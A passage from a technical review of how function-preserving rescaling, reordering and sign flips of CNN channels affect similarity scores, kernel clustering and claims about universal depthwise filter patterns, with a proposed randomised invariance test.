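These are the wrong invariances for a ReLU network, which allows separate factors but no rotations. Take a layer with 100 uncorrelated channels of equal variance. Multiply one channel by 10 and divide the next layer's weights for it by 10. The function is the same, but the CKA between the two versions is

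$$\frac{100 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 99}} \approx 0.20.$$

The opposite error, treating different filters as equivalent, also occurs. The pair of horizontal and vertical Sobel kernels differs from the pair of diagonal edge detectors derived from it earlier only by a rotation or reflection and a common factor. CKA between the two pairs' outputs is therefore exactly 1 before the activation, although the filters look different and a ReLU would make their outputs differ in ways that no later layer can undo.

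Dividing each channel by its standard deviation before computing CKA fixes the first problem, but it doesn't help if one network contains several copies of a channel. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated channels, and an equivalent layer has ten copies of the first and one of the second, with the first channel's outgoing weight divided among its copies. Even after standardising, CKA is 0.77.

Theiss and colleagues examine this problem for fully connected networks with one hidden layer. They show that all the parameter symmetries they consider affect the hidden activations only by reordering, scaling, duplicating or adding channels, or by reversing one of these changes. An added channel has no effect on the output if, for example, its outgoing weights are zero or it belongs to a group whose contributions cancel, but it is still included in any comparison of activations.

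They measure similarity by computing tables like $K$, but without subtracting the means, and taking the correlation between the off-diagonal entries of two such tables. Neuroscientists do the same when they compare a network with brain recordings. For ReLU networks, they prove that the range of scores a single function can produce grows with the width of the layer until it reaches a limit that doesn't depend on the function.

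If the test inputs are in general position and number at most one more than the input's dimensions, adding and rescaling channels can bring the correlation with any reference table arbitrarily close to 1 or −1. For $P$ test inputs, this takes at most $P(P-1)/2 - 1$ channels beyond the layer's minimum, which is 44 extra channels for ten images and 4,949 for a hundred.

These ranges show what is possible when someone chooses the weights deliberately, but not how much the scores vary between networks trained in the ordinary way. Theiss and colleagues also prove that the ambiguity can disappear if one selects, from all equivalent settings, those with the smallest sum of squared weights and biases. Channels that don't contribute to the output then vanish, and the others count in proportion to their contribution. Under a further independence condition, every such setting gives the same table, whatever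 the width. Weight decay pushes networks towards these settings, so a comparison of activations should be more trustworthy after long training with it, unless a normalisation layer interferes.

The theorems don't cover convolutional or deep networks, but two of the constructions clearly still apply, since you can rescale a channel of a convolutional ReLU network or add a channel that no later layer uses.

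### What a failed match means

If many filters have no good match in the other network, the assignment may be poor, the networks may divide the same features differently among their filters, or the networks may compute different functions.

A poor assignment is the easiest problem to check for. One can reorder and rescale a network's filters at random, then match the result with the original. Every filter should match one in the original with similarity 1. If not, the code probably has a mistake, such as a forgotten residual connection. Passing this test doesn't guarantee the best match between two separately trained networks, so it helps to run the joint method several times, visiting the layers in different orders, and keep the result with the highest total. Even then, nobody can prove by search that no good match exists, because the filters of a ResNet-50 can be arranged in about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹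 equivalent orders, according to Ainsworth and colleagues.

A different test is needed when two networks divide features differently among their filters. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six filters for faces where another uses five. A one-to-one assignment then pairs the sixth filter with an almost unrelated one. Allowing each filter several partners can help, as can predicting it as a weighted sum of a few filters in the other network. For example, if one network detects horizontal and vertical edges and the other detects the two diagonals, no pair of filters has a cosine similarity above 0.71, but each filter's output before the activation is an exact weighted sum of the outputs of the two filters in the other network.

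Equally accurate networks can still disagree on many images, so only comparing their outputs input by input can show whether their functions differ. Separately trained networks rarely agree everywhere, so some mismatch between their filters is expected. If the outputs agree on a wide range of inputs but the filters still don't match, the cause is more likely a poor assignment, a different division of features, or one of the accidental symmetries that reordering and rescaling can't remove.

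## Sorting filters into clusters

People often cluster a network's kernels to find out how many kinds of filter it has learned. They nearly always normalise the kernels first, so that strong and weak copies of the same pattern end up together. Normalising determines which kernels count as the same before any clustering algorithm runs.

### What each normalisation merges

Take a common blur kernel $B$, and subtract its mean of 1/9 from every weight to get a second kernel $C$:

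$$B = \frac{1}{16}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 1\\ 2 & 4 & 2\\ 1 & 2 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{144}\begin{pmatrix} -7 & 2 & -7\\ 2 & 20 & 2\\ -7 & 2 & -7\end{pmatrix}.$$

On a uniform patch of brightness 0.9, the blur returns 0.9 and $C$ returns 0. $C$ is a centre-surround kernel, which responds to a spot that is brighter than its surroundings and ignores uniform brightness. Whether a clustering can tell the two apart depends on the normalisation:

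| Normalisation | $B$ and $3B$ | $B$ and $C$ | $C$ and $-C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | different | different | different |
| Divide by the largest absolute weight | same | different | different |
| Divide by the length | same | different | different |
| Subtract the mean, then divide by the length | same | same | different |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the length, ignore the sign | same | same | same |

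Centring raises the cosine similarity of $B$ and $C$ from 0.46 to 1 because it removes the uniform part of $B$, which makes up 79% of $B$'s squared length. If the blur sits in the middle of a 7×7 grid of zeros, the uniform part makes up only about 15%, but removing it still lowers the filter's response to a uniform patch of brightness 1 from 1 to 0.

Dividing by the largest weight and dividing by the length make the same kernels identical, but they leave different distances between the rest. A 3×3 kernel with nine equal weights has length 3 after the first scaling and length 1 after the second. A kernel with a single non-zero weight has length 1 after both. A clustering method that uses squared distances therefore gives the equal-weight kernel nine times as much influence as the single-weight kernel after the first scaling.

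For a depthwise kernel followed by batch normalisation, the mergers in the first and last columns are exact reparameterisations, provided γ changes sign whenever the kernel does. The merger of $B$ and $C$ is never exact for an image kernel, because the sum of the pixels under the window varies from place to place.

### 1.46 billion 3×3 kernels

Gavrikov and Keuper studied the shapes of the kernels in CNN Filter DB after dividing each kernel by its largest absolute weight. The kernels come from 647 models, trained for 11 kinds of task on 71 datasets. More than half of the models, 355, classify ImageNet photographs.

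They described the shapes by principal component analysis, which finds nine perpendicular patterns and orders them by how much of the variation between kernels each one accounts for. Every kernel is the average kernel plus a weighted sum of these patterns. In each cell, the analysis subtracts the average over all kernels rather than the kernel's own mean, so $B$ and $C$ remain distinct. In the full collection, the average kernel is nearly flat and slightly negative, with values between −0.036 and −0.045.

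To compare two groups of kernels, Gavrikov and Keuper made a histogram of the kernels' weights on each pattern and measured how far the two groups' histograms diverge. They then averaged the nine divergences, counting the patterns with more variation more heavily. They call the result the shift between the groups, and report the following:

- Models for different tasks and different kinds of image have similar kernels. The main exceptions are the discriminators of generative adversarial networks, which learn to tell real images from generated ones. Their kernels look almost like untrained ones.
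- Models from the same family, trained for the same task, hardly differ.
- In classifiers, the largest differences between models are in the first and last layers, although people usually expect early layers to be the most alike.
- When they retrained a ResNet-9 from other random starting weights, the shift stayed below 0.00053. For MobileNetV2 it reached up to 0.026.

Multiplying channels by positive factors doesn't change the shift, because dividing by the largest weight removes the factors. Reordering channels doesn't change it either. But flipping the sign of a channel's weights and compensating with γ does change it, unless positive and negative versions of each pattern are equally common.

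The measure also doesn't depend on how the kernels are combined. Randomly shuffling the 8,192 kernels of a 64-to-128-channel layer would destroy the layer's function but leave every histogram the same. Gavrikov and Keuper conclude from the small shifts that a model can be pretrained on almost any sufficiently large and varied dataset. The small shifts make it plausible that networks share a set of 3×3 shapes, but whether pretrained weights help on a new task also depends on how the kernels are arranged, which the two didn't measure here.

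Dividing each kernel by its largest weight makes very small kernels as large as the rest, including those with weights around 0.0001 that may be mostly noise. Every non-zero kernel then has a weight of 1 or −1, so it can't lie close to the origin. Any kernel near the origin must have been exactly zero, or so small that the computer treated it as zero.

### Do sparsity and entropy survive rescaling?

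In the same study, Gavrikov and Keuper give two measures of what they call degenerated layers. They introduce the scaling by the largest weight only later, for the analysis of shapes, so both measures appear to use the raw weights.

*Sparsity* is the share of a layer's kernels whose nine weights all lie between $-\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$. It is below 1% in 56.5% of the layers. The main text doesn't state the value of $\varepsilon_0$ or explain how it was derived. With any fixed value, rescaling could change the measured sparsity without changing the network's function, because a live filter followed by batch normalisation can have very small raw weights.

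This matters for the findings because the average distance between a kernel's highest and lowest weight falls with depth in the collection. A common rule for initial weights has this effect, since it sets their standard deviation to $\sqrt{2/(9C_{\text{in}})}$, which is 0.059 for 64 input channels and 0.021 for 512. With a fixed $\varepsilon_0$, more kernels will then tend to count as sparse in deep layers, even if they matter just as much as those in earlier layers.

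Gavrikov and Keuper found that networks much larger than their task required had more sparse kernels than ImageNet classifiers, especially in deep layers. They suspect regularisation caused this, and the balance between weight decay and gradients derived earlier may explain how. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has small gradients, so with batch normalisation its filters settle at a shorter length. The extra sparse kernels may therefore be a mix of dead kernels and ones that are only short.

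*Entropy* measures how varied the kernels of a layer are. If $\hat a_i$ is the share of the variation that the layer's $i$-th principal component accounts for, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{9} \hat a_i \log_{10} \hat a_i.$$

$H$ is 0 if the kernels differ along only one pattern, and $\log_{10} 9 \approx 0.95$ if the variation is spread evenly over all nine patterns. The average $H$ over all layers was 0.69.

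Multiplying a whole layer by one factor leaves $H$ unchanged, but giving each filter its own factor can change it. Suppose half of a layer's filters contain only the Sobel kernels $G_x$ and $-G_x$, in equal numbers, and the other half only $G_y$ and $-G_y$. Two patterns then share the variation equally, and $H = \log_{10} 2 \approx 0.30$. If the filters in the second half become ten times larger and the next layer compensates, their pattern accounts for 100/101 of the variation and $H$ falls to 0.02. By this measure the layer has lost most of its diversity, although the network still computes the same function.

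The remedy is to scale each kernel as in the shape analysis, dividing it by its largest absolute weight or by its length, so that positive factors can't affect $H$. If the average kernel is also not subtracted, sign flips can't affect $H$ either. The drawback is again that tiny, noisy kernels count as much as large ones, and noise raises the entropy.

High values of $H$ serve to detect layers that were never trained. To derive the threshold, Gavrikov and Keuper drew sets of 2 to about two million random kernels, repeated each draw 1,000 times, and fitted a curve to the lowest entropies they saw. For a layer with 4,096 kernels, the curve gives a threshold of about 0.95. Rescaling kernels by separate factors distorts $H$ less here, because random kernels have no preferred pattern, whatever their size.

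Models trained to resist deliberately altered images had fewer sparse kernels in their deeper layers and higher entropy throughout. This may be a real difference in what the models learn, but this kind of training could also change the sizes of the weights, so the difference needs to be confirmed in folded and individually scaled kernels.

### Clusters of depthwise kernels

Ordinary convolutions have so far yielded no clear clusters beyond the first layer. Depthwise convolutions have, as Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Unseen*, found when they collected more than a million 7×7 kernels, and as many 5×5 ones, from networks trained on ImageNet. They sorted the kernels as follows:

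1. Subtract each kernel's mean and divide the kernel by its length.
2. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Here the compressed code is a single number between 0 and 1.
3. Reconstruct kernels from 500 evenly spaced codes, look at the resulting spectrum of patterns, and divide it by hand into labelled intervals.
4. Compare each trained kernel with reconstructions from 10,000 codes. If the best match has a cosine dissimilarity below 0.3, or 0.2 for 5×5 kernels, assign the kernel to that code's interval. Otherwise, leave it unclassified.

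The labelled patterns were a bright spot on a darker surround ("on-centre"), its negative ("off-centre"), cross-shaped versions of both, and patterns resembling first and second derivatives of such spots. The autoencoder worked poorly for 3×3 kernels, so the researchers mapped each kernel's lowest weight to 0 and its highest to 1, then grouped the kernels with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. That mapping also merges the blur $B$ with $C$.

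The share of kernels that passed the threshold varied widely:

| Network (7×7 kernels) | ImageNet accuracy | Kernels classified |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny, larger training set | 83.9% | 98.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| ConvNeXt Tiny | 82.1% | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Large | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 Huge | 86.3% | 82.1% |
| HorNet Tiny | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| MogaNet Small | 83.4% | 78.9% |
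| ConvMixer | 80.1% | 56.6% |

The largest MogaNet had 55.3%, and one pruned EfficientNet, with 5×5 kernels, had 49.8%.

If dissimilarity means one minus the cosine, as usual, a threshold of 0.3 requires a cosine of at least 0.7. A kernel can therefore pass when the matched pattern accounts for only $0.7^2 = 49\%$ of the variation among its weights. For 5×5 kernels, the pattern has to account for at least 64%.

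A cosine of 0.7 is a loose match, but well above chance. After centring, the cosine between a fixed pattern and a random 7×7 kernel has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{48} \approx 0.14$, so 0.7 is almost five standard deviations from zero. A harder test would use random kernels that are smooth or concentrated near the centre, because these resemble a spot even without training.

The threshold may explain part of the difference between networks. Babaiee and colleagues describe ConvMixer's unclassified kernels as noisy versions of the usual patterns. A kernel goes unclassified when the part that doesn't match a pattern is more than 1.02 times as long as the part that does, so moderate noise can turn a high share of classified kernels into a low one.

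The starting weights matter too. When the researchers started a ConvMixer from the patterns themselves and trained it for 50 epochs, 96% of its kernels passed. Its accuracy was 69.0%, compared with 66.4% for the usual random start. They ran this experiment only once, and the proportions of the patterns suggested that the kernels had changed little during training.

The paper also reports that more accurate models generally had more classifiable kernels. The table gives some support for this across architectures, but the trend often reverses within families. From ConvNeXtV2 Tiny to Huge, accuracy rises by 3.3 points while the share of classifiable kernels falls from 97% to 82%. In the HorNet family, the share falls from 81% in the smallest model to 69% in the largest.

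A one-dimensional code produces a continuous spectrum of patterns, and people chose where to divide it. The shares therefore show that most kernels lie near this spectrum, but not that they form separate groups. For ConvNeXt, a plot of the first three principal components shows distinct clumps of kernels, which is separate evidence of groups.

### What the clusters leave out

Centring subtracts a filter's mean, which gives any narrow blur a positive centre and a negative surround. An on-centre cluster can therefore contain both blurs and centre-surround kernels. Babaiee and colleagues identify the on-centre pattern with a difference of Gaussians, a narrow bell-shaped blur minus a wider one, which neuroscientists use to model cells in the retina. But the clustering can't show that the filters are differences of Gaussians rather than plain blurs.

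The sums of the original weights can help because they measure the response to uniform brightness. The paper reports these sums for ConvNeXtV2. The sums for first-derivative patterns centre on zero, so subtracting the mean changes little in a typical kernel of this kind. The sums of on-centre and off-centre kernels mirror each other, though the on-centre ones have greater overall weight, and cross-shaped kernels have much higher sums. Some kernels in these clusters therefore respond to uniform brightness, unlike a balanced difference of Gaussians.

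Centring can also let a minor detail determine a kernel's cluster. Suppose a kernel is practically a flat average, with weights of about 0.1 everywhere and a ripple of 0.001. Subtracting the mean leaves only the ripple, and dividing by the length then scales the ripple up to unit length.

On-centre and off-centre kernels count as separate clusters, but in some networks this distinction is arbitrary. EfficientNet applies batch normalisation directly after each depthwise convolution, so flipping the signs of both a kernel and its γ turns an off-centre kernel into an on-centre one with the same output. Counting the two types in EfficientNet is therefore meaningful only after batch normalisation is folded into the kernels, so that each kernel's sign includes that of its γ. Since γ usually starts at 1 and may stay positive, the raw counts could be nearly right, but one has to check the signs of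 γ.

In ConvNeXt, which uses layer normalisation, flipping the sign of a single kernel and its γ leaves the function almost unchanged. If 96 channels have values of about size 1 and a mean of zero at some position, flipping one of them shifts the mean by only 2/96 ≈ 0.02. Flipping many at once can shift it much more, so the split between on and off is closer to a property of the function in ConvNeXt than in EfficientNet. In the ConvNeXtV2 models, the split is nearly even if the crosses are counted with the spots.

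### Eight kernels, up to scale and a constant

In *The Quest for Universal Master Key Filters in DS-CNNs*, Babaiee, Kiassari and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim about clusters. They argue that depthwise kernels converge to just eight patterns, and that most trained kernels are approximately $ax + b$, where $x$ is one of the eight, $a$ is a scaling factor and $b$ is a constant added to every weight.

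To test this, they replaced every depthwise kernel in a trained network with its best approximation of this form. If $x$ has mean zero and length 1, the best fit to a trained kernel $y$ is

$$a = \langle x, y\rangle, \qquad b = \bar y, \qquad \text{with squared error } \lVert y - \bar y\rVert^2 - a^2,$$

where $\bar y$ is the mean of the kernel's weights. The best pattern is the one with the largest $|a|$. Since $a$ may be negative, one pattern covers both on-centre and off-centre kernels. The number eight therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier list of clusters, which counted the two signs separately.

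The patterns came from a search on ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. The researchers generated 50 candidates from evenly spaced codes of an autoencoder, then repeatedly removed the one whose loss hurt accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left. They added four new candidates around each of the best ten, searched again, and stopped at eight. These are the accuracies after replacement, without any further training:

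| Patterns available | ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | ConvNeXtV2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original kernels | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced codes | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 25 evenly spaced codes | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 10 evenly spaced codes | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| 8 from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
| 8 random kernels | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

The Huge model loses only 3.5 points when 49,632 kernels are replaced in this way. HorNet is also a useful check because it has a different architecture and was not used in the search.

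The comparison with random kernels shows that the network needs its spatial patterns, but not that it needs these eight rather than, say, eight hand-made spots and edges. The best of eight random patterns typically has a cosine of about 0.25 with a given kernel, so it preserves only about 6% of the kernel's variation. The resulting kernels are almost flat, and accuracy falls to chance, which is 0.1% for 1,000 classes.

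The eight patterns beat the 50 candidates only on the Tiny model, which was the one used for the search. The 50 do better on every other network in the paper. So the search partly fitted the patterns to Tiny, and a search on another network might have yielded a somewhat different set. However, a search on the smaller Pico model found a similar eight, which supports the claim.

Accuracy is also an indirect measure of whether kernels have converged to the patterns. In the 2024 study, 82% of the Huge model's kernels were close to the known patterns, compared with 97% of the Tiny model's. Yet the Huge model lost less accuracy when its kernels were replaced, probably because a larger network tolerates errors in its kernels better. Measuring the distance between each kernel and its replacement would test the claim about convergence more directly.

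The earlier study's results also qualify the word "universal". When Babaiee and colleagues trained a ConvMixer on CIFAR-10, or on only ten ImageNet classes, its kernels had no clear patterns. The patterns seem to require a large and varied set of training images.

### The uniform kernel as a ninth shape

In the replacement test, every kernel keeps its own $a$ and $b$. Adding the constant $b$ is the same as adding $b$ times the uniform kernel, whose weights are all 1. Each replacement therefore combines one of the eight shapes with the uniform one, so the full set has nine shapes.

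For the 3×3 blur at the start of this section, the fit gives

$$B = 0.172\,x + 0.111, \qquad C = 0.172\,x,$$

where $x$ is the pattern they share. The cluster label is the same for both, and $b$ alone determines which of them responds to uniform brightness. Because $b$ always equals the mean of the original kernel, each replacement responds to a uniform patch exactly as the original did, however badly the pattern fits. Repeating the test with $b = 0$ would show how much of the accuracy depends on this. Babaiee and colleagues report results only with both numbers.

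The replacement still greatly reduces how many numbers are needed to describe the kernels. ConvNeXtV2 Tiny has 6,624 depthwise kernels with 49 weights each, or 324,576 weights in all. After the replacement, each kernel has two numbers and a label for one of eight patterns, which makes 13,248 numbers and 6,624 labels.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained networks from the start with the eight patterns frozen. They left only $b$ trainable, arguing that the pointwise layer after the depthwise convolution can absorb $a$. As shown earlier, this is not exactly true in ConvNeXt, because there is a layer normalisation between the two layers. This doesn't invalidate the result, because the other weights can adapt during training, but it means that a frozen network isn't simply the original network written differently.

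The frozen ConvNeXtV2 Tiny reached 82.7%, compared with 82.5% for trainable kernels and 82.9% for trainable kernels with extensive pretraining. The other three ConvNeXtV2 sizes also fell between their two baselines. HorNet Tiny lost half a percentage point. Each result comes from a single run, because repeated training on ImageNet required too much compute.

In the paper's derivation, $b$ is a constant added to all the weights of a kernel, so these networks have the ninth shape too, the uniform kernel. But the description could also mean that the code trained only the layer's ordinary bias, which is added to the output. In that case, the uniform kernel would be missing and the result would be stronger.

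The experiment is evidence that eight shapes are enough, which is different from showing that training converges to them. The depthwise kernels hold only about 1% of ConvNeXtV2 Tiny's 28 million parameters, and training could adjust all the others. There is no run with eight frozen random kernels, or with eight other smooth ones, so we can't tell how much the particular shapes matter once the rest of the network is trained around them.

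On small datasets, the frozen patterns did better than kernels learned from scratch. With 2,040 training images of flowers, ConvNeXt Tiny reached 85.1% with the eight patterns, 81.8% with depthwise kernels taken from an ImageNet network, and 75.7% with ordinary training. The eight patterns also come from ImageNet networks, so using them is a form of transfer too. Fixing the kernels to a few clean shapes may help by removing noise that training on a small dataset can't correct.

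### Replacing the eight kernels with formulas

Lindeberg and colleagues went one step further and replaced the eight extracted kernels with formulas. All of them build on a discrete version of the Gaussian bell curve,

$$T(m,n) = T_{\sigma_x}(m)\,T_{\sigma_y}(n), \qquad T_\sigma(n) = e^{-\sigma^2} I_n(\sigma^2),$$

where $I_n$ is a modified Bessel function and σ sets the width. Filter 8 is $T$ itself. Filters 1 to 4 are differences between neighbouring pixels of $T$, one for each direction on the grid. Filters 5 and 6 are differences between the pixels on either side, horizontally and vertically. Filter 7 sharpens the image by subtracting a multiple of $T$'s second differences from a single central pixel.

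The widths are very small. With σ = 0.6, the central weight of $T$ is 0.52 and each of its four nearest neighbours is 0.09. After the extracted Filter 8 is shifted and scaled into a blur with sum 1, its corresponding weights are about 0.51 and 0.10, so the formula fits it well.

They chose the widths in six ways and tested each by the same replacement procedure on ConvNeXtV2 Tiny. The best, Method B, matches how far the weights of the idealised and extracted kernels spread from the centre, and gave 65.7% accuracy. The others gave between 61.0% and 64.0%. One of them minimised the squared distance between the weights, first with a single width per filter and then with separate horizontal and vertical widths. The second version fits more closely by construction, but its accuracy was lower, 62.3% compared with 63.8%. A small distance between two kernels is therefore a poor guide to how well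 one can replace the other.

They then trained networks with frozen kernels, three runs each. The other weights started from a pretrained network, and each idealised kernel took the place of the trained kernels it resembled most. Here are the results next to the replacement test, with the 76.7% and 83.0% from Babaiee and colleagues:

| Kernels in ConvNeXtV2 Tiny | Without further training | After training the other weights |
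|---|---|---|
| Trained individually | 83.0% | 82.79% |
| Eight extracted patterns | 76.7% | 82.70% |
| Eight formulas, Method B | 65.7% | 82.55% |

(In the last column, the first row is a newly trained network whose kernels were trainable too.)

The formulas are 11 points less accurate than the extracted patterns without further training, but only 0.15 points less accurate after it. Accuracy after further training is therefore a weak test of whether the kernels are equivalent, because the other weights make up for most differences between them. Accuracy without further training (the first column) depends much more on the exact shapes, and by that measure the idealised kernels are clearly not equivalent to the learned ones.

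Lindeberg and colleagues also let training adjust the widths. The accuracy rose only to 82.61%, but the widths of the Filter 8 kernels spread out, with a mean of about 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The researchers take this spread as a sign that the network benefits from different amounts of smoothing. Since the accuracy hardly changed, the widths may equally have spread because the loss barely depends on them, so training did little to keep them close together.

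The uniform part matters for most of the kernels in this experiment. Of the 6,624 kernels, 4,176 were assigned to Filter 8 and 915 to Filter 7, which together make up 77%. For these two patterns, the base level determines whether a kernel responds to uniform brightness. The remaining 23% belong to derivative patterns, whose weights sum to about zero anyway.

In a footnote, Lindeberg and colleagues call the filters' scale and base level inessential. Their replacement test can't support this claim, since every kernel kept its own fitted $a$ and $b$. The frozen networks offer some support, because the extracted patterns and the formulas led to nearly the same accuracy, even though the extracted patterns all sum to zero and the formulas for Filters 7 and 8 sum to 1. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sums, because the two sets also differ in shape and the network with the extracted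 patterns may have had trainable constants.

A possible explanation is that ConvNeXt's residual connections carry each block's input, including its uniform brightness, past the depthwise convolution to the ordinary convolutions between the stages. A network trained with zero-sum kernels could then still use this information, so the base level may not be needed to reach a given accuracy. However, setting $b$ to zero in a network that is already trained changes the function.

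## Testing whether a finding depends on the chosen weights

Clusterings, rankings, pictures and similarity scores can all depend on the sizes, signs and base levels of the kernels. To test whether a particular result does, an analyst can change the weights at random in ways that preserve the network's function and repeat the analysis. If the result changes, it depends on which of the equivalent weight settings the analyst started with.

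### The test step by step

1. Turn the claim into something that code can compute from the weights, such as a grouping or a ranking of filters. Decide in advance how large a change would overturn it.
2. Repeat the analysis on the original network with different random seeds. Clustering algorithms often start from random guesses, and this step measures how much the result varies for that reason alone.
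3. Draw a random change for every set of channels, from the changes that the network allows and the ranges below. Layers that share channels through a residual connection get the same draw.
4. Apply the changes to a copy of the network, in evaluation mode and double precision. Check that its outputs match the original's on fresh inputs.
5. Run the whole analysis on the copy, including any normalisation and thresholds. Undo the reordering before comparing individual filters.
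6. Do this for 50 copies. Report the original result, the median and range over the copies, and the range of the random factors.

These ranges are large enough to expose most problems without causing numerical trouble:

| Allowed change | Random draw |
|---|---|
| Order of the channels | Any order, all equally likely |
| Positive factor on a channel before a ReLU | $2^k$, with $k$ a random whole number from −3 to 3 |
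| Factor on a raw filter before batch normalisation | The same, with a random sign |
| Constant at each position of a DNA filter | Normal, with the standard deviation of the layer's weights |
| Mixing between two convolutions with nothing between them | A random rotation |

Multiplying by a power of two, such as 2 or 1/8, causes no rounding because computers store numbers in binary. If only ReLU channels are rescaled this way and their order is kept, the outputs should match the original outputs exactly, provided the software always adds numbers in the same order. Any difference then points to a mistake in the code. Reordering channels causes small rounding errors because it changes the order of the additions.

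With batch normalisation, a small factor on the raw filter can make the adjusted variance from the earlier derivation, $\alpha^2(v+\varepsilon)-\varepsilon$, negative. With α = 1/8 and ε = 10⁻⁵, this happens if the channel's variance $v$ is below about 0.0006. Such channels should get a factor of at least 1.

In *Neural Teleportation*, Armenta, Judge and colleagues (2020) ran the output check on a fully connected network. They made 100 copies using positive and negative factors with magnitudes between 0.1 and 1.9, and the loss changed by about 10⁻¹⁰ on average. Their method also works with activations that don't allow rescaling, because it replaces the activation $f(x)$ with $\tau f(x/\tau)$, where τ is the channel's factor. A copy of a GELU network made this way computes the same function but has a different activation. It doesn't belong in the test, because training the original architecture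 could not have produced it.

The inputs in step 4 have to be new because some changes, such as those Zhao and colleagues construct from a finite batch, preserve the outputs only on the data used to find them.

Fifty copies are enough to detect a finding that fails often. If the finding holds in all of them, one can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 6% of copies drawn this way. With 20 copies the limit is 14%, and with 100 it is 3%. If the finding fails, repeating the test while changing only the orders, only the factors or only the constants shows which of them is responsible.

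### Four filters that change groups

Take a one-dimensional layer with one input channel, no biases and four filters, each with two weights. A ReLU follows, and then a single output that adds up the four channels with the weights shown here:

| Filter | Original weights | Next-layer weight | Factor | Rescaled weights | New next-layer weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 2) | 2 | 1/2 | (2, 1) | 4 |
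| B | (5, 3) | 1 | 2 | (10, 6) | 1/2 |
| C | (2, 4) | −1 | 1/2 | (1, 2) | −2 |
| D | (3, 5) | 1 | 2 | (6, 10) | 1/2 |

On the input (1, 2), the original channels have values 8, 11, 10 and 13, and the output is 16 + 11 − 10 + 13 = 30. The rescaled channels have values 4, 22, 5 and 26, and the output is again 30. The two versions give the same output on every other input as well.

The distances between the filters do change:

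| Pair | Distance, original | Distance, rescaled | Cosine similarity, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.41 | 9.43 | 0.997 |
| C and D | 1.41 | 9.43 | 0.997 |
| A and C | 2.83 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| B and D | 2.83 | 5.66 | 0.88 |
| A and D | 3.16 | 9.85 | 0.84 |
| B and C | 3.16 | 9.85 | 0.84 |

With Euclidean distance, the best two groups are {A, B} and {C, D} before rescaling, and {A, C} and {B, D} after it. Both k-means and joining the closest pairs give these groups. The first grouping separates filters that put more weight on the left cell from those that put more on the right, while the second separates short filters from long ones. Cosine similarity gives {A, B} and {C, D} both before and after rescaling.

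For larger layers, the adjusted Rand index is a convenient measure of how much a grouping changes. It is 1 for identical groupings and averages about 0 for random ones. For the two Euclidean groupings here it is −0.5, because no two filters that share a group in the first grouping share one in the second.

Cosine similarity passes the test in this example because the only change is to multiply each filter by a positive factor. If batch normalisation followed, it would pass only after the folding described earlier, and if these were DNA filters, only after the centring.

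### How far similarity scores move in practice

Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, ran a test of this kind on three networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet). He rescaled each network 50 times, with factors drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, and compared the last hidden layer's activations on 25,000 images before and after rescaling. A perfect measure of functional similarity would have scored every rescaled copy as identical to its original.

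CKA, the similarity score from the section on comparing networks, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94 instead of 1. Another method compares the distances between pairs of images in the two sets of activations, and its scores averaged between 0.84 and 0.96. A third method rotates one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible, and the remaining distance was 23% to 30% of the largest possible value.

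For comparison, CKA between networks that really differ was 0.36 to 0.54 for different architectures and at most 0.06 for a trained network and an untrained one. Rescaling of this strength could therefore explain a difference between 0.97 and 0.92, but not one between 0.92 and 0.45.

Armenta concludes that none of the eight measures that returned a value recovered the exact equivalence. But one of the eight compares the networks' predicted probabilities, which exact rescaling doesn't change. Its readings of up to 0.001 can only be numerical error, and they confirm that the copies were correct. Another measure is just the CKA score expressed as an angle, so the evidence comes from six separate measures.

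The size of the movement depends on the range of the factors. For a wide layer of uncorrelated channels with equal variance, the CKA between a network and its copy is approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{E}[\tau^2]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{E}[\tau^4]}},$$

where τ is a channel's random factor and E its average over the draw. This gives 0.75 for factors between 0 and 2, and 0.49 for the powers of two recommended above. Armenta's scores are higher than 0.75, probably because the channels in real networks are correlated. His range is also lopsided. In a layer with 2,048 channels, about 100 factors fall below 0.1, but none exceeds 2. Powers of two from 1/8 to 8 treat enlarging and shrinking alike.

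### What each remedy costs

If a result fails the test, the most obvious remedy is to put every network into a canonical form before the analysis. The result is then the same for all equivalent copies, but a tiny change in the weights can change the canonical form a lot. Suppose we sort a layer's filters by their first weight, and two of them are (1.00, 5) and (1.01, −5). Raising 1.00 to 1.02 makes them swap places, so a change of 0.02 in one weight moves the sorted list by a Euclidean distance of 14.1.

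*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves that every rule for sorting two or more vectors has such jumps if the vectors have at least two entries. Its theorem on reflections implies that every rule for choosing the sign of a tanh filter with two or more weights also has jumps. If the first weight must be positive, for instance, (0.01, 3) stays as it is, while the nearby filter (−0.01, 3) becomes (0.01, −3). For a single number $x$ whose sign is arbitrary, the absolute value $|x|$ is a canonical form without jumps, and *When and How to Canonize* (2026) shows that it is the best choice for a learning system.

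Many analyses need only part of the canonical form. Clusterings and histograms don't depend on the order of the filters, so it's enough to standardize the filters' lengths. Scaling to length 1 is unstable only for filters near zero, where a tiny change in the weights can turn the scaled filter in any direction, so one should set dead filters aside first.

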